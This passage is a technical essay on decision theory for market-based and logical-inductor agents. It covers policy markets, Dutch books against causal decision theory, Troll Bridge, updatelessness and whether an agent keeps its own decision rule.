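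Mutual cooperation is one possible pattern. Each agent always expects 0.5, and both nearly always cooperate. The agents use a shared random device to coordinate occasional rounds in which one tests an action while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 receives only 0.2 in those rounds, so its record steadily worsens and the agent may reject it.

This shows that cooperation is compatible with the definition, but not that two independently built agents would cooperate. The theorem also allows agents that defect in nearly every round. The tests in the construction are also unrepresentative. A hypothesis that recommended cooperating and promised 0.6 would receive 0 in its tests, because the other player defects in all of them. The coverage condition allows this, since it lets the agent decide which rounds count as tests.

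### Putting money behind policies

Unlike an auction, which always gives the decision to the highest bidder, a policy market chooses by lottery. Investors put money behind policies, and each policy's chance of being chosen is proportional to its backing. The decision maker then takes money from those who backed the chosen policy and gives it to those who backed the others. The further the result fell short of the best possible outcome, the more she takes.

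Suppose investors put $90 behind taking the $5 and $10 behind taking the $10, so the agent takes the $5 with probability 90%. Each time it does, it gets half of the best possible result, and the market charges the backers of the $5 a twentieth of their stake. They have $85.50 left after the first such round and about $44 after the fourteenth. Backers of the $10 pay nothing when the agent takes the $10. A rich investor can delay the shift toward the $10 by adding money behind the $5, but she loses some of it every time the agent takes the $5.

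This market is modeled on EXP3, an algorithm for bandit problems. EXP3 gives each option a weight, picks an option at random with probabilities based on the weights, and then updates the weights according to the result. It divides the result by the probability of picking that option, just as a decision market with a lottery scales its payments.

How the market calculates charges matters when every policy falls short. Suppose one policy always falls 50% short and the other 25%, and the market charges the chosen policy's backers a fixed fraction of their stake for each percentage point. Money stops moving on average when the worse policy still has about 41% of it, because the better policy's backers also pay, and the lottery picks their policy more often. The market can avoid this by dividing each charge by the probability of choosing that policy and sharing the proceeds among all investors,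 including those who paid, in proportion to their stakes. If the charges are small, money then keeps moving towards the better policy on average.

Investing in such a market is risky even for someone who knows the odds of every outcome, because the best policy may still turn out badly and its backers pay when it does. Conditional markets give steadier estimates of each policy's value, but they don't protect against false prices for policies the decision maker never tries. One suggestion is therefore to run both, using the policy market to choose and conditional prices only to reduce the effect of chance on the payments.

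A standard statistical method shows how this could work. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of being drawn and would bring $10. Dividing results by the odds gives an estimate of $100 if the lottery picks it and $0 otherwise. The average is right, but the individual estimates vary enormously. If a conditional market forecasts $9, the decision maker can use

estimate = forecast + (result − forecast) ÷ odds

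when the lottery picks the policy, and the forecast alone when it doesn't. The estimate is now $19 a tenth of the time and $9 otherwise, which still averages $10. If a rich trader holds the forecast at zero, the estimates go back to $100 and $0. A false price can make the estimates noisier, but it can't change their average as long as the market fixes the price before the draw. The suggestion came with a guess that an optimality theorem could be proved along these lines, but without a proof.

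### Regret or reward

EXP3 and the auction have different goals. Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by following the best available policy. Measuring regret requires a definite reward for every untaken option. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean minimising reward, and give a version of Newcomb's problem as an example.

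Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option yields 0.25 + p/2, and the second yields p/4 more.

| Agent always takes | Its reward | Other option would have paid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Second option | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The auction agent learns to take the first option and earn 0.75, because a hypothesis that recommends that option and predicts a reward of 0.75 is correct. An agent that minimises regret takes the second option and earns a third as much. In problems of this kind, the auction agent generally chooses as EDT recommends. Someone who favours CDT would say that the second option is better, as the regret figures indicate.

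Low regret also requires randomness in some problems. In the earlier choice between a certain 0.5 and an option that pays only if the agent refuses it, any predictable agent has a regret of 0.5 in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise, but they don't want a definition of rationality to depend on that ability.

### Bad promises and long waits

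The auction doesn't need a lottery, but it still makes the agent try bad actions. In the $5 and $10 example, Boast wins again in round 10, after saving $11, and in every sixth round from then on. Each of these rounds costs the agent $5.

A shrinking allowance makes such rounds rarer. If Boast were first on the list and received the sample allowance, it would get about $288 over the first million rounds. Once Ten could afford its full bid, each win would cost Boast more than $5, so Boast could win fewer than 60 times. But the agent can't refuse to test a hypothesis just because its promise is absurd. If a single test could destroy the agent, later rewards would not make up for that loss.

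A small allowance also delays good hypotheses. With the sample allowance, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5, the price of the $10 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the allowance shrank with the square root of n rather than with n, the hypothesis would need only about 660 rounds, but the limit on the agent's average overestimate after 1,000 rounds would rise from about 0.012 to 0.10. Both allowances satisfy the theorem, which constrains the agent's behaviour only in the long run.

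Conditional bets could achieve something similar with a rule of trying any action that enough people will back at sufficiently aggressive odds. That would work only if honest bettors had enough money to trigger a trial whenever a manipulator tried to prevent one. In the auction, the allowance eventually provides this money.

### Rewards that depend on earlier decisions

The theory covers agents that want the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. A farmer who decided this way would never plant anything, because planting takes work now and the harvest comes later. An agent that cares only about the present also has no reason to preserve its decision rule for the future.

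A simple extension would let hypotheses bid for rewards that arrive several rounds later. But if each decision has its own auction, another bidder can ruin a long plan by buying one essential step. The agent could instead sell a whole sequence of actions for a single price, but it must then decide whether a later bidder can force the sequence's owner to sell.

If the owner can refuse to sell, a hypothesis that starts with a lot of money could buy rights far into the future and use the steady income to keep competitors out. Forced sales cause a different problem, called the hyena problem. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin flip on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 after heads or 5 after tails. The average reward is 10, so a sensible bidder should be willing to pay up to 10 for the action and its reward.

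Now suppose a second bidder waits for the coin flip. After heads, it offers slightly more than 10, forces a sale and collects 15. After tails, it doesn't bid, and the original owner gets 5. The owner can then expect only about 7.5, so an alternative action that pays a guaranteed 8 would win the auction on day 1, even though the original action pays 10 on average.

The owner could prevent this by naming its selling price for each result in advance, 15 after heads and 5 after tails. It would then have to track every event that might change the reward, though the original decision required only the average. A separate prediction market could supply those prices, but tying it too closely to the auction might bring back the unreliable forecasts for untaken actions that the auction was meant to avoid.

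*Economy of Minds* (2026) gives a guarantee for auctions that hand over control step by step, provided bids are accurate. Suppose every bid is within 0.01 of what the bidder's action is worth, counting all later rewards and assuming the best choices afterwards. The bidder with the best action may bid 0.01 too little and the winner 0.01 too much, so the winner's action is at most 0.02 worse than the best available. Over 50 steps, these losses add up to at most 1, or less if later rewards count for less. The hyena problem makes accurate bids hard to get, because a bidder who expects to lose its best results to someone else will bid less than its action is worth.

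## Reflective consistency: would the agent keep its own decision rule?

An agent that will face many decisions has a reason to ask whether its present rule will serve it well later. The question contains three separate demands:

- No bookmaker can offer the agent a series of bets that it will accept and that is sure to lose it money.
- The agent never wants to bind its later self by fixing now what it will do then.
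- The agent trusts its later beliefs, expecting them to be at least as accurate as its present ones.

Market arguments deal with bets and beliefs. A logical inductor sets prices that no fast trader can exploit, which implies that it trusts its own later prices. But an agent whose prices are all accurate may still want to constrain its own future choices, so avoiding bad bets isn't enough for reflective consistency.

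### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who can profit from anyone who follows CDT. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

If he buys a box, it has a 25% chance of holding $3, so it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents on average. EDT therefore recommends buying nothing. A decision market would give the same advice, because traders whose bets on a box's contents counted only if he bought it would also value the box at 75 cents.

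A follower of CDT treats the contents as fixed. A box is empty only if the seller predicted that he would take it, and she can't have predicted that he would take both. He must therefore believe that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding the money. That box looks worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

Since EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate an expected loss, Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that turns the offers into a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box, and for now he treats that purchase as an event outside his control, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He pays the 20 cents, although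 he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

### Defending the buyer

The buyer would be safe if nobody could predict him, but the seller only has to predict him slightly better than chance. Suppose he always buys a box and she is right 55% of the time. She can put in $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box then looks worth $1.05 or more to him, but the one he takes is worth only 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

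The buyer would gain 50 cents on average by tossing a coin, since the seller would then be right only half the time. However, he never has a positive reason under CDT to toss one. If the seller can see the toss and empties both boxes in response, CDT recommends against tossing, and the buyer goes back to picking a box himself.

The buyer could also be more cautious. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a buyer who has no single probability for the contents and judges each box by the least favourable probability he considers possible. He would decline both boxes in the sale but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) shows that in similar cases CDT recommends the risky option only to a risk-neutral agent. In the box sale, though, a risk-averse buyer would have to turn down an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, which is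 a lot of caution for such small stakes.

Another defence is that the buyer's choice may not be evidence about the boxes. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, mentions philosophers who think that people deliberating about an act should treat it as independent of the past. If they are right, followers of EDT would value the boxes as followers of CDT do, and would buy one too.

Another repair makes the buyer follow whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. Buying nothing is 20 cents better than paying to cancel, so he no longer pays the fee. But this doesn't help him when there is only one decision, and it can make his choices depend on irrelevant details. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, someone decides whether to eat a peppermint before a predictor examines him for Newcomb's problem. Under one version of the repair, he must take one box, though he would have taken both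 if nobody had offered him the peppermint.

EDT can also lead people to change their minds. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a player who follows EDT will pay in advance to commit to taking only one, but will want to take both once she has seen the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this change is easier to defend, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents after she looks. The buyer, by contrast, learns nothing and loses no influence over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday, and he values the same purchase differently only because it is now his turn to choose.

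### Betting on the gap between two estimates

Abram Demski turned this change of view into a general argument in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, which claims that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent if the utility it expects action a to cause, E[U | do(a)], differs from the utility it expects given that it takes a, E[U | a].

To illustrate the bets with the two boxes, suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to take either box, and the seller always predicts that he will take one of them. He gives box 1 a 50% chance of holding the money, so under CDT his expected gain from buying it is 50 cents. Conditional on buying it, however, his expected loss is 25 cents.

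1. Before he chooses, a bookmaker offers him a contract for 20 cents. If he takes box 1, it pays him 50 cents minus whatever he gains from the box. If that number is negative, he pays the bookmaker. If he doesn't take box 1, no money changes hands.
2. He thinks there is a 50% chance that he will take box 1, in which case the contract would pay 75 cents on average. It is therefore worth 37.5 cents to him, and he buys it.
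3. While he is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. He now evaluates his options by CDT, which says box 1 would bring him 50 cents. On that estimate the contract would pay him nothing if he took box 1, and it certainly pays nothing if he takes box 2.
4. He sells the contract whichever box he takes, and has lost 10 cents.

The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that the buyer doesn't. The buyer also learns nothing between the two offers that would justify selling.

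Demski's buyer could still refuse the contract in step 1 if he knew the second offer was coming, because he could foresee selling at a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered a similar scheme, in which the seller lets the buyer undo his purchase for a fee. They added the Monday offer because a buyer who expected to undo his purchase might never buy. Unlike Demski's buyer, who can avoid a loss by foreseeing what he will do, their buyer loses money because of that foresight.

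The buyer may also be certain that he will take box 2, in which case a contract on box 1 is worthless to him. Demski accepts that the argument covers only actions the agent might take. It therefore doesn't affect a CDT follower who is certain that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She agrees with EDT about what she will get by taking both boxes, and disagrees only about what she would get by taking one.

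If the agent thinks an action is merely unlikely, the bookmaker's profit is small. The standard for a logical inductor rules out unlimited profit for the bookmaker but allows small profits, so an agent could meet it even if its two estimates for a rare action differed for a long time.

One critic considered an agent that intends to take box 2 but sometimes takes box 1 by accident because it explores. The contract then has value only when those accidents happen. The agent sells the contract back only when it takes box 2 as intended and the contract is worthless, so the agent doesn't always lose. Demski replied that CDT is supposed to give good advice to every kind of agent, including those that explore, and that CDT would still advise this agent to accept the losing bets.

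The argument requires only that the two estimates agree, not that an agent calculate both from conditional probabilities, as EDT does. Demski thinks that calculating them this way leads to a different mistake.

### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge safely and nothing by not crossing. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. Demski's post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives a version in which the only bad reason is exploration, so the agent would always be safe if it crossed deliberately.

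An agent that follows EDT and reasons well about logic refuses to cross, even if it starts out believing the bridge is safe. Let P be the claim "if the agent crosses, it loses 10".

1. Suppose the agent can prove P. Its prices respect proofs, so its conditional forecast for crossing is −10, and it prefers to stay.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10.
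3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can follow this reasoning.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and stays where it is.

Experience then supports the agent's belief, since it crosses only when exploring and loses 10 each time.

The argument depends on making the market's prices agree with everything the theorem prover had proved, a repair that worked for the $5 and $10 bills. Loosening this requirement might block step 1. But Demski thinks that would be an arbitrary exception, because tighter agreement with logic usually makes an agent harder to exploit.

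Demski proposes giving the agent a separate estimate of what each action would bring about. This estimate should match the conditional forecast in practice, but the agent shouldn't calculate it from conditional probabilities. Suppose the separate estimate for crossing is +10. A proof of P would lower the conditional forecast to −10, but the agent would still act on the separate estimate and cross deliberately, so the troll would let it pass. The existence of a proof therefore no longer makes P true, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the conditional forecast can stay at +10 too. The two estimates never differ in practice, so a bookmaker has nothing to exploit.

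This solution needs a way to make the estimates agree, which *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* doesn't construct. It considers adding contracts on what would happen under each action, which would remain in force whichever action the agent takes. These contracts cause difficulties in a small version of Newcomb's problem, where the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the opaque box.

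Suppose the richest traders believe that taking both boxes always adds $1, while a few others believe that it yields $1 in total. The agent takes one box and gets $10. The rich traders conclude that taking both would have yielded $11, and the price of the contract on taking both rises to $11. The others, who had bet on $1, probably lose their money even though nothing has proved them wrong. Conditional contracts would have refunded their bets. Refunds can therefore protect both a rich trader with a false forecast and a minority that may be right. Demski presents this as a conjecture that still needs checking.

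### Paying to bind a later self

Garrabrant constructed a case in which a market agent wants to bind itself even though its prices are right. The agent again takes either $5 or $10 every day, and its utility is

U = (A + 100 × b × Q(A=5 | b=0)) ÷ 1000

A is the amount the agent takes, and b is a fair coin flip that comes up 0 or 1. The agent learns b before it chooses. Q is a forecast by a much more powerful predictor, which doesn't know b but can work out what the agent would do in either case. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward when Q gives a high probability that the agent would have taken the $5 had b been 0.

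| Takes when b = 0 | Takes when b = 1 | Utility if b = 0 | Utility if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| $5 | $10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| $5 | $5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| $10 | $5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The agent ends up taking the $10 almost every time, although it would do nearly six times as well by taking the $5 when b is 0.

The traders don't correct this because they know b when they set the day's prices. If b is 0, the $10 yields 0.010 and the $5 yields 0.005. If b is 1, Q's forecast is a fixed number that today's action can't change, so the $10 is again worth 0.005 more than the $5. The better policy earns its reward only when b is 1, but it does so because of what the agent would do if b were 0. No contract on the day's actual choice pays out on that connection, so even a trader who understood it couldn't bet on it.

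The day before, the market probability that b = 1 is still 50%. The agent expects 0.010 if it leaves its later self free to choose and 0.0575 if it binds itself to take the $5 when b is 0, so it would give up as much as 0.0475 to bind itself. Garrabrant counts this as a failure of reflective consistency, although the agent need not accept any losing bets.

People sometimes face similar choices. Someone who wants to be able to keep a secret may refuse to comment on rumours even when she knows nothing. This is slightly awkward socially, but it means people can't infer anything from her silence when she does know something.

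*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a simpler problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average, while one that would refuse gains nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, both CDT and EDT recommend refusing.

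Not everyone thinks a rational agent must avoid such conflicts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. People known to refuse may be blackmailed less often, but she is already facing blackmail, so Schwarz says she should pay. Schwarz adds that a designer could make an agent resist blackmail without changing its decision rule, by giving it enough pride that it would rather face ruin than pay. But an agent that gave itself that pride in advance would still be binding its later self.

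### Choosing a policy by earlier prices

An updateless agent avoids this conflict by using its earlier beliefs to choose a whole policy. With ordinary probabilities, it can go back to what it believed before it learned b, choose the policy worth 0.0575 and follow it. But a logical inductor has no reliable starting beliefs to go back to, because its first prices can be almost anything before traders have had time to correct them.

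*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise in which the agent makes its decision on day n by using prices from an earlier day to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices on day n as input and returns an action. If the earlier day comes before traders know b, that day's prices favour taking the $5 when b is 0. The agent can still use everything traders have learned since then, but only as the policy specifies.

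It is hard to choose how early that day should be. Suppose that on day n the agent always uses prices from day √n. On day 10,000, it chooses its policy by the prices of day 100. It can then bind itself about anything the market learned after day 100, but it judges policies no better than it could on day 100. An earlier day would cover more cases but make the agent's judgement worse. Demski offers no principled way to choose the day and calls the method a "dirty hack", though one that solves more problems than any other known method.

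For some problems, even the earliest day may be too late for the agent to choose its policy. Suppose a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it picked its policy while still unsure whether it existed, it would choose to plant them. But if its axioms already describe the agent, it may be able to infer that it exists before it picks any policy.

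The right day can also depend on the predictor. In a version of counterfactual mugging from Demski and colleagues, Omega's coin is biased and the agent first sees some practice flips. If Omega considers what the agent would do after those same flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it did see, so no fixed delay can give the right answer in both cases.

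The policies are also hard to describe. A logical inductor prices only finitely many claims on any day, and a claim that lists all of its prices is longer than any claim it prices. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post by Demski, suggests choosing policies that depend on only a few key beliefs, but leaves open how to choose those beliefs.

A different approach used universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that never see any proofs, to try to provide better starting beliefs. According to *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, the resulting agent was uncertain about which logical theory was true, but it needed to be uncertain about the results of computations.

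Policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge either. Using earlier prices can delay when the agent finds the proof that crossing is bad, but the day whose prices it consults keeps moving forward, so it eventually finds the proof.

The method might make an agent reflectively consistent if the agent chose one policy for a whole series of decisions. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that the agent would have little reason to replace such a policy with another that runs equally fast, because it could use the later prices to work out what the other policy would do and do the same. Demski expects someone could prove a theorem along these lines. But the agent would have to keep the policy it chose early on, even if further thought gave it a better idea of which policy to use.

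### Trusting later beliefs and later decisions

Logical inductors do come to trust their own later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that today's price for a claim is approximately today's forecast of its price on a later day. If claims kept trading at 40 cents when their forecast price was 60 cents, traders could make an unlimited profit by repeatedly buying them and selling them later.

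A stronger theorem covers the probabilities the market assigns now, conditional on facts about its future prices. For example, given that its later price for a claim will be above 90 cents, the market assigns the claim a probability of at least about 90%. Both theorems describe the long run and guarantee nothing about any particular day.

Garrabrant's agent has this kind of trust in its later self's beliefs, but still wants to bind its later self to act on them differently than it otherwise would. The day before it learns b, it prices b = 1 at 50 cents, expects the next day's price to average 50 cents, and knows that the next day's price will be more accurate.

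The theorems don't guarantee good forecasts for actions the agent never takes. If a rich trader will hold the forecast for the $10 bill at zero tomorrow, today's market can base its forecast on tomorrow's prices and still make the same mistake.

Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent also trusts its later decisions. They first consider an updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy at once. They prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on how it behaves. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it and therefore has the same utility. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles every choice at once has no later decisions to trust.

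An updateless agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button on two occasions. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too. It would gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

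Demski and colleagues prove that this agent won't strictly prefer to modify itself either, but only under stronger assumptions, which rule out coordination problems of this kind and allow each modification to change only one choice. The agent must also value leaving a choice to its later self at least as highly as the best action it could name now. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

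They call these results sketches and say that logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable updateless theory. Demski also mentions a colleague's theorem about self-modification in agents that use logical inductors. The theorem assumes that the agent faces no problems like Newcomb's and gets feedback on what would have happened if it had acted differently. Those assumptions exclude most of the cases that cause trouble here. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that people could supply some of the feedback by correcting forecasts that look badly wrong.

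### When a market prices its own decision rule

None of these theorems covers a decision market that prices a change to its own decision rule. The analysis below applies the earlier results to that case, but its conclusions are unproven inferences.

Suppose the energy company follows the max rule and cancels bets on rejected options, and someone proposes that it switch to a lottery with scaled payments. Traders bet on the company's average profit over the next ten years under each rule, and the company chooses the rule with the higher price.

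The company now uses the max rule to decide whether to replace that same rule, so the rule's faults can keep it in place. If the company keeps the rule, it refunds every bet on switching. A rich trader who profits from false forecasts can therefore block a switch to the lottery, just as a wealthy bettor can block a policy. Market prices would then favor keeping the rule because nobody had tested the alternative. The market would be reflectively consistent in a narrow sense, but this would not be evidence that the rule was any good.

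A decision market with accurate prices can lead an agent to give up its own decision rule. Suppose Garrabrant's agent opens two markets on its total utility over the next 1,000 days. One is conditional on the agent continuing to decide by each day's prices, and the other on its binding itself to take the $5 whenever b is 0. Traders know only today's b, which is 0, and the predictor will know whether the agent has bound itself. Binding lowers the agent's utility by 0.005 today and raises it by an average of 0.0475 on each of the other 999 days, or about 47 in all. The agent therefore binds itself, though it would have refused if the contracts had covered only today's utility.

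Traders in the daily markets couldn't price the better policy because no action on a single day was equivalent to adopting it. They can price it if adopting the policy is one of the actions and the contracts cover enough later decisions.

A market whose prices measure causal effects may also replace its own decision rule. Suppose a lottery with scaled payments makes the decision in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor can't foresee the draw. Taking both boxes then gets the higher price. But suppose the market opens before the predictor makes a forecast, and the options are to keep this rule or to adopt one that always takes one box. Committing to one box is then worth far more, because under the present rule the predictor will usually leave the opaque box empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that CDT itself recommends paying for such a commitment, provided the agent makes it before the predictor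 observes the agent.

The company could get honest forecasts for both rules if it chose between them by lottery and scaled the payments. Keeping the rule and switching are actions like any others, so the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies, with the same assumptions about traders. But the company would occasionally have to adopt the less promising rule and keep it for ten years.

A permanent change is harder to test. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn whether such a change was a good idea, because it never gets to see all the consequences. The company can use ten years of profits as a substitute, but traders will then ignore any harm that comes later. And if the new rule abolishes the market, somebody outside it must still pay the traders who bet on the change.
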